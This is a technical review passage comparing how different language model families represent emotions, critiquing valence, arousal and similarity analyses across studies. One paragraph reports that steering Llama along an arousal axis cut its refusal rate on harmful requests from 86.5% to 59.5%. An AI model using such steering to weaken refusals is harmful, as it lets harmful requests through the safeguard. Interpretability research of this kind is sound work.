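Gemma-4-E4B probably still represents valence at layer 17. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports a CKA of at least .73 between any two of the model's layers, so the overall arrangement of the emotions changes only gradually. The published correlations cover only the first component, and valence may have moved to the second or third because some other difference between the stories grew larger. Something similar could explain the early layers of Apertus. On Apertus's own stories, the correlation is almost exactly .015 at every layer from 2 to 8, as it would be if a few very large coordinates determined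 the first component. In that case, the two depth profiles would show at which layers valence is the largest difference between emotions, rather than where each model begins to represent it.

In Gemma 2 27B, valence grows stronger with depth, as it does in Apertus. Hollowell found correlations of about .45 to .55 in the early layers and an average of .74 across layers 27 to 34. Early valence is therefore not a trait of the Gemma family as a whole. The two Gemma models differ in generation, size and training, and the studies used different stories, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

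### Why arousal is less stable

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, the second component's correlation with arousal depended more on which model wrote the stories than on which model read them. It reached .45 in Apertus and .43 in Gemma on Gemma's stories, but no more than .21 in either model on Apertus's stories. Because Apertus also had the higher correlation on Gemma's stories, an advantage for a model's own writing can't explain the difference. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of arousal, but they did not test this. Each emotion also had only nine stories, too few to cover all 100 topics, so differences in topic don't cancel out as they did in the Claude study, which had 1,200 stories per emotion.

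Hollowell used that larger design and found an arousal correlation of .67 in Gemma 2 27B (95% interval .48 to .80), almost the same as Claude's .66. But Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, because the result depends on the set of emotions and on the layer. In random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal fell on a component other than the second about two-thirds of the time, and the median correlation dropped to .43. With the sign of the component held fixed, the correlation was −.28 at layer 10, .47 at layer 17 and −.41 at layer 26. It was consistently positive only from layer 27 onward.

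The amount of variance each component explains accounts for much of this. In Gemma 2 27B, the first component explains 26.7% of the variance, the second 13.4% and the third 11.6%. The first explains about twice as much as the second, so using different stories or a nearby layer seldom changes what it represents. When two components explain exactly the same amount of variance, any rotation of the pair fits the data equally well. The second and third are close to equal, so a small change in the data can spread arousal across both. At layer 26, the second component alone had an absolute correlation of only .41 with arousal, but the best combination of the second and third reached .71.

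The choice of emotions also affects whether a component can pick up arousal. The 27 emotions in the Reddit data include many pleasant and unpleasant ones but hardly any calm ones. When Llama rated them from −1 (very calm) to +1 (very activated), only sadness and disappointment scored below 0, relief scored 0, and the other 24 scored above 0. Without emotions like "serene" or "sleepy", the list has little variation in arousal for a component to pick up. The six emotions in the study by Xing and colleagues also vary little in arousal, since sadness is the only subdued one.

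Arousal also depends more on context than valence does. Love is almost always pleasant, for example, but it can be calm or passionate. When Sun and colleagues tested Llama on isolated words from a lexicon, the correlation with human ratings was .71 for valence but only .23 for arousal. Hollowell found a similar gap in Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had combined information from different words.

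The models still appear to contain information about arousal. When Hollowell fitted an arousal axis to several components of Gemma 2 27B, the correlation rose to .89. When Sun and colleagues steered Llama along its fitted arousal axis at full strength, the arousal of its text rose by .50 on a five-point scale, according to an automatic rater, and its valence hardly changed. But the direction of the arousal axis is less certain than that of the valence axis. For each model, Sun and colleagues fitted one pair of axes to human ratings and another to the model's own ratings. The cosine between the two valence axes was above .90 at every layer, while the lower bound for the two arousal axes was only .65.

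The studies also disagree about the shape that valence and arousal form together. Choi and Weber found a V, with neutral comments at the tip and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms, because strong feelings of either kind tend to be arousing. Sun and colleagues describe a circle in all three of their models. They support this with the emotions' average distance from the center divided by the standard deviation of that distance, a ratio that is infinite for a perfect circle. It is 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.1 for Qwen3-8B and 2.8 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a filled disc would also score 2.8, so the evidence for a circle is reasonable in Llama-3.1-8B and weak in Qwen3-14B. The shapes may differ partly because Choi and Weber placed neutral comments on the map, while Sun and colleagues subtracted them from every emotion.

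### What two models can share with the ratings and not with each other

Suppose the first axes of two models both correlate with human valence ratings at .75. Their correlation with each other could still be low. If the two models correlate with the ratings at $r_1$ and $r_2$, their correlation with each other, $r_{12}$, can lie anywhere in this range:

$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}\ \le\ r_{12}\ \le\ r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

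If two models each correlate .75 with the human ratings, the correlation between them, $r_{12}$, can be anywhere from .125 to 1. It is about .56 if the models differ from the ratings in unrelated ways, and higher if they differ in the same ways, for example if both place "proud" lower than people do. The range is even wider for arousal. Claude's .66 and Gemma 2 27B's .67 are nearly equal, but they are compatible with any correlation between the two arousal axes from −.12 to 1.

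Similar axes can also affect behavior differently. Sun and colleagues steered their models along the arousal axis while the models answered harmful requests. At a strength of .30, Llama's refusal rate fell from 86.5% to 59.5%. Qwen3-8B's fell only from 89.5% to 87.5% at a strength of .45, and reached 67% at a strength of 3. This may be because Qwen's activations are larger, which would make the same steering strength relatively weaker. Correlations with human ratings can't test this explanation, because they don't depend on the scale of the activations.

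The larger limitation is that the two axes cover little of the emotion geometry, in these models as in Claude. Xing and colleagues report that the first component explains between 30% and 46% of the variance, compared with 27% in Claude, but six emotions have at most five components, so even an equal split would give each one 20%. The variance is spread even more widely in the distances that Choi and Weber measured. In Gemma-2-9B, about 17 directions effectively share it, out of a maximum of 19 for their 20 categories, so a two-dimensional map leaves most of it out.

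In Gemma 2 27B, valence ratings account for about half of the variation along the first component, and arousal ratings account for somewhat less than half along the second. When these shares are weighted by the variance each component explains, valence and arousal together account for roughly 20% of the differences between the emotion vectors. The remaining 80% could be the same or entirely different in another family.

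## How similar are the emotion spaces of different families when compared directly?

Human ratings of valence and arousal account for only about a fifth of the differences between emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B. To find out whether families share the rest, researchers extract emotion vectors from several models with the same procedure and compare the models' full tables of similarities between emotions. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) does this for twelve text models and 21 emotions. Xing and colleagues did it for three models that take text and images, using six emotions and seven sets of stimuli.

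### Twelve small models and 21 emotions

Jeong used the base and instruction-tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma-3 1B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent five families, because the two Llamas share a name and a developer, though Jeong counts them as separate families.

The list contains 20 emotion words, such as "brooding", "grateful" and "hostile", plus "neutral". Every model processed the same short third-person passages. Jeong recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage, averaged by emotion, and subtracted the average over all 21 categories. This gives each model one vector per category and a table of 210 cosines, one for each pair of vectors. The RSA score for two models is the Spearman correlation between their tables.

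For each model, Jeong chose the layer with the lowest average cosine between the 21 vectors, reasoning that the emotions are most separate there. In the tuned models other than Gemma-3, the chosen layers lie between 38% and 54% of the way through the network. But the average cosine is a poor measure of how the emotions are arranged. The vectors sum to zero, so if they all have the same length, their average cosine is exactly −.05 at every layer, and only differences in length can raise it.

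| Comparison | Range of correlations | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1, tuned | .919 | – |
| Nine pairs from different families, tuned, without Gemma-3 | .742 to just under .919 | .825 |
| Base and tuned version of one model, without Gemma-3 | .918 to .985 | .950 |
| Gemma-3 1B and the five other models, tuned | .527 to .625 | .575 |
| Gemma-3 1B base and all eleven other models | .17 to .25 | about .21 |

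The ten correlations among the five tuned models other than Gemma-3 1B average .834. The lowest is .742, between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Without the comparison between the two Llamas, the average is .825, which means the ranks in one family's table account for about 68% (.825 squared) of the variation in another's. Model size makes no visible difference within this range, since the average is .825 both for the three pairs of models under 4 billion parameters and for the six cross-family pairs that include Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B.

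A shared valence distinction probably can't explain all of this similarity. Eight of the 21 categories are pleasant and eleven are unpleasant, so any two models that separate these groups will have similar tables. But if two tables shared only their first component, their correlation would roughly equal the share of each table's variation that component explains. In Gemma 2 27B, that share is about 50% to 60%. It may be higher with Jeong's shorter list, but it would need to exceed 80% to produce the observed average correlation by itself.

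There is less evidence that models from the same family are more alike, because the two Llamas are the only pair from the same family. Their score is the highest of the ten, but this would happen one time in ten if family made no difference. Their base versions also correlate highly, at .910, but this is hardly independent evidence because each base model is so similar to its tuned version.

### The evidence for "nearly identical"

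Jeong calls these geometries "nearly identical" and the correlations "unusually high even for repeated runs of the same model". The study contains no repeated runs with new random seeds. In the closest equivalent, Jeong extracted vectors from tuned Llama 3.2 with two software libraries, and the two tables correlated at .99999. This shows that the libraries produce the same numbers, but not how much a table would change with new passages or after retraining the model from different random weights.

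Nearly all of the Gemma 2 tables that Hollowell resampled agreed with the originals at above .99. Hollowell used a different score and far more text per emotion than Jeong, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the Gemma 2 result gives no reason to think that .83 would be high for a repeat run.

Families differ more from each other than base and tuned versions of one model do, although Jeong also describes the differences between families as comparable to the noise between those versions. The base–tuned correlations are .985 for Mistral, .975 for Qwen, .950 for Llama 3.1, .922 for SmolLM2 and .918 for Llama 3.2. They average .950, although Jeong gives their mean as .927. With a correlation of .950, one table leaves about 10% of the variation in the other unexplained, compared with about 32% between families. The base–tuned difference also isn't pure noise, because tuning changes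 a model's weights. Only Llama 3.2 fits Jeong's description, since its tuned version is as close to tuned Llama 3.1 (.919) as to its own base version (.918).

The number of passages matters too, and Jeong reports it inconsistently. The methods section describes several passages per emotion, but an appendix describes 21 emotion-labeled passages, which would be one per category. With a single passage, the "guilty" vector would reflect that passage's topic, length and last words as well as guilt. All twelve models processed the same texts, so these accidental features would be the same for every model and would raise the correlations. Using new passages for each model would probably lower them. Some changes to the procedure within a single model reduced the correlation far below .74, so the choice of procedure can matter even more.

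Jeong correctly rules out an ordinary significance test in the text, but the title of one figure gives a p-value of about $10^{-50}$ from such a test. Jeong did not shuffle the emotion labels to find a chance level, though doing so would almost certainly confirm that .74 is above chance for 21 emotions. The results therefore support strong similarity between families, but "nearly identical" obscures clear differences.

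Leaving out Gemma-3 1B also strengthens the claim. When it is included, the average for tuned models falls from .83 to .75 across all 15 pairs. Jeong has a reason to treat it separately, since almost all of its activations point in nearly the same direction, which makes cosine comparisons unreliable. But one caption also describes a correlation of .7 as the threshold for inclusion in the main group. If Jeong used that threshold to select models, some of the agreement within the group results from that selection.

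### Two models with similar geometry and opposite behavior

Jeong then looked for a link between emotion geometry and behavior, using the Model Temperament Index, a set of tests Jeong had developed earlier. In one test, a model answers a factual question correctly, and a simulated user then insists on a wrong answer for five turns. Tuned Qwen 2.5 abandoned the correct answer in eight of ten scenarios, and tuned Llama 3.2 in two of ten. Another test measures whether a model follows instructions about form, such as replying in exactly three sentences, and on this Llama scored .85 and Qwen .61. Despite these differences, the emotion tables of the two models correlate at .813. This is slightly below the average for the ten pairs, although Jeong describes it as slightly above.

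Jeong concludes from this that the differences in behavior arise outside the emotion representation. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, as Jeong partly acknowledges. A proper test would compare many models to see whether those that behave less alike also have less similar tables. A correlation of .81 also leaves about a third of the variation unexplained, which could include differences that affect behavior.

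It isn't clear why emotion geometry should predict these behaviors. Whether a model keeps to a fact under pressure might depend on how strongly a vector such as "nervous" activates during the argument and how that affects the reply, neither of which a similarity table shows. It need not depend on how close the model's "guilty" vector is to its "sad" vector.

### Three models that process text and images

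Xing and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Ministral-3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of stories written by different language models, two collections of face photographs (AffectNet and RAF-DB), and two sets of generated images, one of portraits and one of scenes. Each set has 1,200 stories or 3,000 images per emotion, except RAF-DB, which has 281 to 500 images, so the vectors depend much less on individual examples than Jeong's do. The design also lets the researchers vary the model and the stimuli separately.

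| What differs | Pairs | CKA, median | CKA, range | RSA, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 21 | .99 | .94 to 1.00 | .95 |
| The stimuli | 63 | .90 | .69 to .98 | .66 |

The CKA values overstate the similarity because Xing and colleagues used standard CKA, which is high for six vectors even when they are unrelated. They shuffled labels only for the held-out test, but their published variance shares imply that CKA with shuffled labels would average from .66 for the generated portraits to .89 for one set of stories for Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL.

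If the chance level is .80, a CKA of .99 is 95% of the way from chance to a perfect match, while a CKA of .90 is only halfway. Interpreted this way, CKA gives much the same result as RSA, whose chance level is 0. The models agree closely when they process the same stimuli, and changing the stimuli alters the geometry far more than changing the model does. The lowest CKA between two stimulus sets, .69, is about what shuffled labels would produce.

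Most of the difference between stimulus sets comes from RAF-DB. Within each model, RAF-DB's median RSA with the other six sets is .04, compared with .75 among those six. In the RAF-DB vectors, disgust is closer to happiness and fear is closer to anger, whereas in the other sets disgust is more often near anger and fear near surprise. All three models have the RAF-DB arrangement, and their RAF-DB tables correlate at .87 to .93.

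So two unrelated models can arrange emotions very similarly for one collection of photographs, while the same model produces almost unrelated arrangements for two collections with the same emotion labels. High agreement on shared stimuli shows that the models extract similar information from them, but it doesn't establish that the models share one fixed emotion geometry. This also limits what can be concluded from Jeong's correlations, which rest on a single set of passages.

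The three models are also less varied than they appear, because InternVL3.5 uses a language model based on Qwen3. Before any alignment, its story vectors have a cosine of .93 to .94 with those of Qwen3-VL, and its image vectors have a cosine of .66 to .72, so the two models evidently still share much of their coordinate system. Ministral-3, from Mistral AI, has cosines near 0 with both. A third of the 21 comparisons between models are between the two related models, and the rest compare Ministral-3 with one of them. The Ministral-3 comparisons also have a CKA of at least .94, so the result does not depend on the related pair.

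### Predicting the sixth emotion

The held-out test is less prone to inflated scores. It leaves one emotion out of the fit, then uses Ministral-3 to predict that emotion's vector in Qwen3-VL. The average cosine between the predicted and actual vectors was .31, compared with 0 before alignment, and scores were higher than with shuffled labels for every stimulus set.

A cosine of .31 sounds weak, but five emotions don't fully determine the rotation, so even two models with identical geometry would score far below 1 if their raw coordinates were unrelated, as they are here. If $p_1$ to $p_5$ are the shares of variance that the five principal components of the six vectors explain, the highest average score for such a pair is approximately

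$$1 - \frac{25}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} 1/p_k}$$

If all five components explain 20%, the formula gives 0, so six equally spaced emotions would fail the test completely even if the two geometries were identical. For the actual data, the published variance shares give these limits, with a range where the two models' shares differ:

| Stimuli | Held-out cosine | Approximate limit for identical geometry |
|---|---|---|
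| Stories by Gemini 3.1 Pro | .13 | .13 |
| Stories by Qwen3-Max | .34 | .34 to .39 |
| Stories by Qwen3-VL | .38 | .38 to .40 |
| AffectNet | .30 | .33 to .35 |
| RAF-DB | .23 | .27 to .30 |
| Generated portraits | .45 | .51 to .62 |
| Generated scenes | .36 | .36 to .46 |

The limits average about .36, so the observed .31 is close to the best possible score. The Gemini stories have the lowest cosine, but it matches their limit. Their six emotions are more evenly spaced, so each is harder to predict from the others. These near-limit scores agree with the CKA and RSA results, but a test with six emotions can distinguish little. On the Gemini stories, the scores for no correspondence and identical geometry differ by only .13.

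Scores for individual emotions vary for a similar reason. On the stories by Qwen3-Max, the held-out cosine is .54 for disgust and .50 for anger, but .20 for surprise and .17 for sadness. Disgust and anger tend to be close together, so a fit that includes one already determines much of the other's direction. A low score for sadness doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent sadness differently.

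Xing and colleagues repeated the test with Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 27B. Comparing each with the three other models in both directions gives 42 scores per size. The median is .36 for both sizes, so the 27B model is no closer to the others than the 12B model is. Every score exceeds the researchers' threshold of two standard deviations above the shuffled average. The Gemini stories again score lowest and the generated portraits highest, as expected from the limits. These results add a third family and show that the isolation of Gemma-3 1B in Jeong's study does not extend to all Gemma-3 models.

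CKA, RSA and the held-out test all measure relations among emotions, so their scores could be high even if two models represented emotions in unrelated parts of their activation spaces, as Claude does with its separate vectors for the speaker and the other party. To test whether models share more than the arrangement of emotions, Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL without using any emotion vectors. They passed 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general collection of labeled images, through both models and aligned the resulting activations. This rotation raised the average cosine between matched AffectNet vectors from 0 to .47. A rotation fitted on 3,000 neutral faces instead raised it to .70, while a random rotation gave .02.

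The six emotions therefore relate similarly to other visual content in both models, as well as to one another. These cosines may understate the match, because 3,000 images don't fully determine a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, and with 100 ImageNet photographs the cosine was only .14. For vectors from the Qwen3-Max stories, the same rotations gave cosines of only .29 and .21. Even so, the rotated vectors, including those from the stories, changed the target model's output.

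### How similar families are on ordinary text

Similar emotion geometry would be less remarkable if different families represented most things alike. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured how similar models' representations are while developing a way to detect copied models. They used debiased CKA to compare seven pretrained models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen families on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. None of the seven derives from another.

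The debiased scores between these models range from .61 to .80, with an average of .69. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B score .774. When Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to .46. Training therefore makes the models more alike, but much of the similarity is present without it. Even an untrained network gives different activations for different texts, so two such networks show some similarity when they process the same questions.

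These figures can't be compared directly with the correlations from Jeong or from Xing and colleagues, because the measures differ. They do suggest that similar geometry across families is normal and that emotions may be just one example. Both studies compared only emotions, so we can't tell from their results whether families represent emotions more similarly than other concepts. A direct test would compare emotions with an equally long list of other concepts, such as animals or occupations, using the same models and measure.

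The overlap that Llama 3.2 shows for emotions also appears in the data on ordinary text. At layer 18, Tang and colleagues found an average debiased CKA of .80 between base and tuned versions of the same model, and .65 between models that do not derive from each other. But base Qwen3-1.7B was slightly closer to base Qwen2.5-7B (.685) than to its own tuned version (.674). Similarity between two models, whether in emotions or in general, is therefore an unreliable sign of common origin.

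### The models that researchers have compared

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Jeong's largest has 8 billion parameters, and the largest that Xing and colleagues tested has 27 billion. The more recent *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (November 2026) covers a similar range, with seven instruction-tuned models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 families. Researchers use open models because they need the activations inside a model, and developers of closed models don't give outsiders access to them.

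These comparisons include none of the strongest systems of late 2026, and they give little basis for predicting how similar those systems' emotion spaces are. Agreement did not increase with size among Jeong's five models, or from the 12B to the 27B version of Gemma-3, but the strongest systems differ from these models in training as well as size.

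## How much do the results depend on stimuli, layer and precision?

Jeong applied the same procedure to every model and found correlations of .74 to .92 between models. When Jeong kept the model the same and changed the procedure, the correlation fell to as little as .02. The results of two studies of Mistral 7B with different procedures can therefore differ more than the results for Mistral 7B and Qwen within one study.

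### Reading a passage or writing a story

In Jeong's comparison of twelve models, each model read ready-made passages. Researchers can also extract emotion vectors from text that a model writes itself. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), an earlier paper, tried both methods. For the generation method, a model wrote ten short stories per emotion, and Jeong recorded its activations halfway through each story. For the reading method, the model read three passages per emotion, and Jeong recorded its activations at the last token.

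Generation gave a lower average cosine between emotions in all seven models that allowed a comparison. Jeong concluded that generation separates emotions better and supported this with a test on SmolLM2 ($p = .007$). But the test compared ten averages with three, and .007 is the lowest p-value possible with groups of this size. Each average left out only one story or passage, so the averages within each group shared most of their data and were not independent.

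Jeong also found no model in which opposite emotions had a negative cosine. In tuned SmolLM2, for example, "happy" and "sad" had a cosine of .32. This may be due to what Jeong subtracted, which was the average activation on neutral text rather than the average over all emotions. Suppose that emotional stories of both kinds differ from neutral text by a shared part $s$, and from each other along a direction $d$ at right angles to it. The vectors are then $s+d$ and $s-d$, and their cosine is

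$$\frac{\|s\|^2-\|d\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|d\|^2}$$

This cosine is positive whenever the shared part $s$ is longer than $d$, and it equals .32 when $\|s\|^2$ is about twice $\|d\|^2$. Subtracting the average of the two vectors leaves $d$ and $-d$, whose cosine is −1. So two studies of the same activations can report cosines of opposite sign for the same pair of emotions.

In the twelve-model study, Jeong measured how much such choices matter by building emotion tables in several ways for the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong then correlated each model's tables with one another.

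| What differs between the two tables | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or generating, both in 16-bit | .091 | .355 |
| Settings used for generation | .019 | .033 |
| Generating in 16-bit or 8-bit | .215 | .527 |
| Reading in 16-bit or generating in 8-bit | .409 | .325 |

Unrelated tables with 210 entries typically correlate by about .07 in either direction, so .091, .019 and .033 are hard to distinguish from 0.

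The second row covers eight settings that Jeong changed together:

- five prompt templates or one
- ten stories per emotion or one
- always choosing the likeliest next token or sampling
- a limit of 256 tokens or 100
- recording halfway through the story or at its last token
- the middle layer or the best layer
- chat formatting or none
- subtracting neutral text or the average over all emotions

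Many papers would describe both versions simply as "generation".

However, Jeong defines the versions inconsistently. The text describes version B as the original 8-bit generation run, identical to version D, while a figure caption describes B as a 16-bit run. The text can't be right, because B and D would then have the same correlation with version C, the 16-bit run in the third row, and the reported values for Mistral are .019 and .215. The caption fits these values better, but it gives B the original settings, which C is also supposed to have, so it is unclear exactly which settings B used.

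Jeong also misinterprets the last row. A higher correlation means less disagreement, so someone who took .409 as the effect of precision for Mistral, when the actual value is .215, would underestimate the disagreement. Jeong says they would overestimate it, and also reverses the direction of the error for Llama.

The first and third rows don't involve B, so those results still hold. However, the first row doesn't isolate the difference between reading and generating, because the two tables also use different layers, token positions and subtractions. The near-zero values in the second row are weaker evidence because one version apparently used a single story of at most 100 tokens per emotion, so the low correlation may mostly reflect the choice of story. A repeat run with the same settings would test this.

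As Jeong warns, a correlation between tables from two studies doesn't show which difference in procedure caused the disagreement. In Mistral, changing both the method and the precision gave more agreement (.409) than changing either one alone (.091 and .215). Both low values involve the 16-bit generated table, which may be the least reliable of the three.

### 16-bit and 8-bit numbers

In the earlier study, Jeong ran the two larger models in 8-bit because they didn't otherwise fit in the graphics card's memory. This format rounds the weights coarsely. The correlations of .215 and .527 suggest that the rounding rearranges the emotions considerably, but each version of the model also wrote its own stories. A small rounding difference can change one word and, as a result, the rest of the story. The two tables therefore probably differ in their texts as well as in precision.

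Hollowell tested precision on the same texts. In Gemma 2, story vectors extracted in 16-bit and 32-bit formats had an average cosine of at least .999994. Running the same extraction on a newer type of graphics processor made a larger difference, of a few parts in a thousand. These figures are for single-story vectors before any subtraction, which removes much of what the vectors share and can make the remaining error relatively larger. They also don't rule out a large effect from 8-bit rounding, which is much coarser. A clean test would run the 8-bit and 16-bit versions on the same stories. Differences in precision don't affect Jeong's comparison between families, because all twelve models ran in 16-bit.

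### When one direction dominates the activations

In that comparison, the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlates at only about .2 with every other model, including its own tuned version. Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, the degree to which a model's activations point in the same direction. Jeong measures it as the average cosine similarity between activations on 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday." This average is .49 in tuned Mistral 7B and .997 in base Gemma-3 1B.

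Suppose each activation is the sum of a part $m$ that all texts share and a part that is specific to the text. If the specific parts are at right angles to $m$ and to each other, and all have length $\ell$, the average cosine is

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\ell^2}$$

At .997, the specific part accounts for .3% of the squared length. In tuned Mistral it accounts for about half.

A large shared part doesn't lower the correlations by itself, because subtracting the average over all emotions removes it. Adding the same huge vector to all of Mistral's activations would raise its anisotropy to .997 without changing its emotion table. Something that accompanies high anisotropy must therefore cause Gemma's low correlations.

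A few very large directions may also vary between texts for reasons unrelated to emotion, and dominate the cosines. The spread of the cosines fits this explanation, with a standard deviation of .333 in base Gemma-3 1B, compared with .093 to .130 in the models outside the Gemma family.

The other possibility is numerical error. From about layer 12 of 26 onward, the model's 16-bit calculations produced invalid values. A likely cause is overflow, since this format can't hold numbers above 65,504. Jeong took the emotion vectors from layer 9, where the values were still valid, but could not determine how much of the .997 was a numerical artifact. Running the model in 32-bit, or in the wider-ranging 16-bit format that Hollowell used, would help show how much was. Until someone does this, the correlation of .2 is not good evidence that Gemma-3 1B arranges emotions differently.

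It may seem natural to correct each table for its model's anisotropy by subtracting a baseline and dividing by the spread. Jeong tried this at first, then realized that it can't change the result. Let $s$ and $t$ be the entries of two tables, and rescale them as

$$s' = \frac{s-a_1}{b_1}, \qquad t' = \frac{t-a_2}{b_2}, \qquad b_1, b_2 > 0$$

The rank order of the entries in each table stays the same, so the Spearman correlation does too. For the Pearson correlation, the subtracted constants have no effect, and the divisors cancel:

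$$\frac{\text{cov}(s',t')}{\sigma_{s'}\,\sigma_{t'}} = \frac{\text{cov}(s,t)/(b_1b_2)}{(\sigma_s/b_1)(\sigma_t/b_2)} = \frac{\text{cov}(s,t)}{\sigma_s\,\sigma_t}$$

A correction can help only if it changes the vectors before the cosines are computed. Suppose a model places joy at (10, 1), contentment at (−10, 1), fear at (10, −1) and anger at (−10, −1), and the first coordinate reflects passage length. The cosine is .98 between joy and fear and −.98 between joy and contentment. Rescaling the cosines can't reverse that order, but removing the first coordinate does, giving −1 for joy and fear and 1 for joy and contentment.

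Hollowell found that a few high-variance coordinates made the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B appear to disagree on how strongly the 171 emotion vectors align with the model's activations on neutral dialogues. After subtracting the average activation, Hollowell measured a correlation of −.12 between the two versions. Leaving out 21 high-variance coordinates of the 3,584 raised it to .96, and leaving out just one raised it to .77. None of 200 random choices of 21 coordinates had a similar effect.

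Removing dominant directions can improve one result and worsen another. In vectors that Hollowell built from the token embeddings of base Gemma 2 2B, it raised the correlation with human valence ratings from .030 to .485 but lowered the correlation with arousal ratings from .195 to .125. It is also not always necessary, since without it Hollowell's map from the smallest to the largest base model placed 99.4% of held-out emotions nearest to their own vectors. Jeong did not try it on Gemma-3 1B, and instead recommends treating similarities as unreliable when anisotropy exceeds about .95.

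### Which layer to compare

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers need a rule for choosing which layers to compare. They can choose the best layer in each model by some criterion, use the layer at a fixed fraction of each model's depth, or search for the two layers that match best.

Jeong uses the first rule, choosing the layer with the lowest average cosine. In tuned SmolLM2, which has 24 layers, the average was .960 at layer 6, .357 at layer 12, .407 at layer 18 and .930 at layer 24. The emotions are evidently harder to separate near the start and the end. But four measurements in one model can't show that the middle is best in every architecture, as Jeong suggests it is. When Jeong later applied the rule to more layers, the lowest average was at layer 11 in the tuned model and layer 13 in the base model.

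Choosing the layer at a fixed fraction of a model's depth leaves less room for picking one that happens to give a good result. Hollowell uses two thirds of the depth, which is 17.33 for the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, and rounds it to 17. In the base model, the second principal component correlates with human arousal ratings at .499 at layer 17 and at .656 at layer 18. The base 27B model reaches .668, so the correlation seems to increase a lot with model size when the 2B value comes from layer 17, but barely when it comes from layer 18. Hollowell had named layer 18 in advance as a check and does not treat the increase as established.

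Arousal again seems to be split between the second and third components, which together capture about the same amount of it in all six Gemma 2 models. The difference between sizes may therefore lie in how the models divide arousal between these two components. A full similarity table doesn't depend on the order of the components, so it is more stable from one layer to the next.

Comparing full tables can still mislead if the layers are at different stages of processing. In the 2B and 9B models, the table becomes very similar to the one at two thirds of the depth (a score of .97 or more) within the first 21% to 27% of the layers. In the 27B models, this takes until halfway through. Comparing a smaller model with a 27B model at 30% of the depth would therefore use a 27B table that has not yet reached that similarity.

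The last layers are also a poor choice for comparing models. The tables of the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B correlate at .99 at layer 43 but only .82 at layer 45, the final layer. Comparing only final layers would show about as much difference between these two versions as Jeong found between families. Hollowell traced the change to the base model, and it appeared again in two new extractions.

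Searching for the best-matching layers avoids assuming that models reach the same stage at the same relative depth, but it biases similarity scores upward. To prevent this, researchers can choose the layers using some emotions and measure similarity on others. They can also report scores across a range of layers, as Hollowell proposes for arousal.

### Human-written and machine-written text

Most of the evidence on emotion geometry comes from stories that language models wrote. Hollowell notes that the Gemma 2 results describe how the model represents emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction", not emotion in ordinary text. Xing and colleagues found that the source of the text affected the geometry more than the choice of model did, and *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found that the source changed the arousal correlation in both models.

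Reichman and colleagues used synthetic sentences, which were neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. They compared these with eight human-written datasets in English and five other languages, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi stories and German plays from the 18th and 19th centuries. For each emotion, they computed the cosine between its average vectors in the human-written and synthetic text. They also computed a stress score, which is the squared mismatch in distances between activations as a share of the total squared distance.

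| Model | Cosine, English | Cosine, other languages | Stress, English | Stress, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | .84 | .84 | .15 | .18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | .93 | .94 | .22 | .22 |
| OLMo-2, base | .88 | .83 | .59 | .61 |
| OLMo-2, tuned | .90 | .89 | .32 | .43 |
| Ministral | .94 | .93 | .21 | .24 |

The directions agree well in all three families, and almost as well in other languages as in English. But the averages don't show how close the vectors for different emotions are. A cosine of .84 for anger would mean little if the human-written "anger" vector were just as close to the synthetic "joy" vector.

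The distances agree less well. Even at the lowest stress score, .15, the typical mismatch is about 39% of the typical distance (the square root of .15). After tuning, the directions match better in both Llama and OLMo-2, but stress rises in Llama and falls in OLMo-2. The stress scores also vary widely. For base OLMo-2 on English text, the average is .59 and the standard deviation is .85. Reichman and colleagues compute stress from activations with the same emotion label, so it doesn't directly measure whether fear is as close to anger in human-written text as in synthetic text.

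A more practical test is to extract an emotion vector from one dataset and use it on another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, did this with the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They made vectors for six emotions from each of several datasets. In each test, a vector had to identify which of two texts expressed its emotion, so guessing would be right half the time. They then replaced each dataset's own vectors with vectors from scenarios that a language model had written. Averaged over the emotions, the accuracies are:

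| Test texts | Llama, own vectors | Llama, borrowed | Gemma, own vectors | Gemma, borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions | .93 | .93 | .94 | .95 |
| Dialogues | .88 | .89 | .93 | .93 |
| Tweets | .75 | .79 | .76 | .77 |

The borrowed vectors work as well as the dataset's own, and valence alone can't explain this. If the other five emotions were equally common, a vector that only separated pleasant from unpleasant texts would identify anger about 60% to 70% of the time, but the borrowed anger vector reached 91% on event descriptions in Llama. Each accuracy is the best result from any layer, so the absolute values are somewhat too high. This applies to both kinds of vector, so it should not greatly affect the comparison between them.

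This shows that emotion vectors can be interchangeable between datasets within one model, not between models. The similarity between datasets also depends on the layer. In Gemma's early layers, vectors for the same emotion from different datasets had low and sometimes negative cosine similarities, and they became similar only from the middle layers onward.

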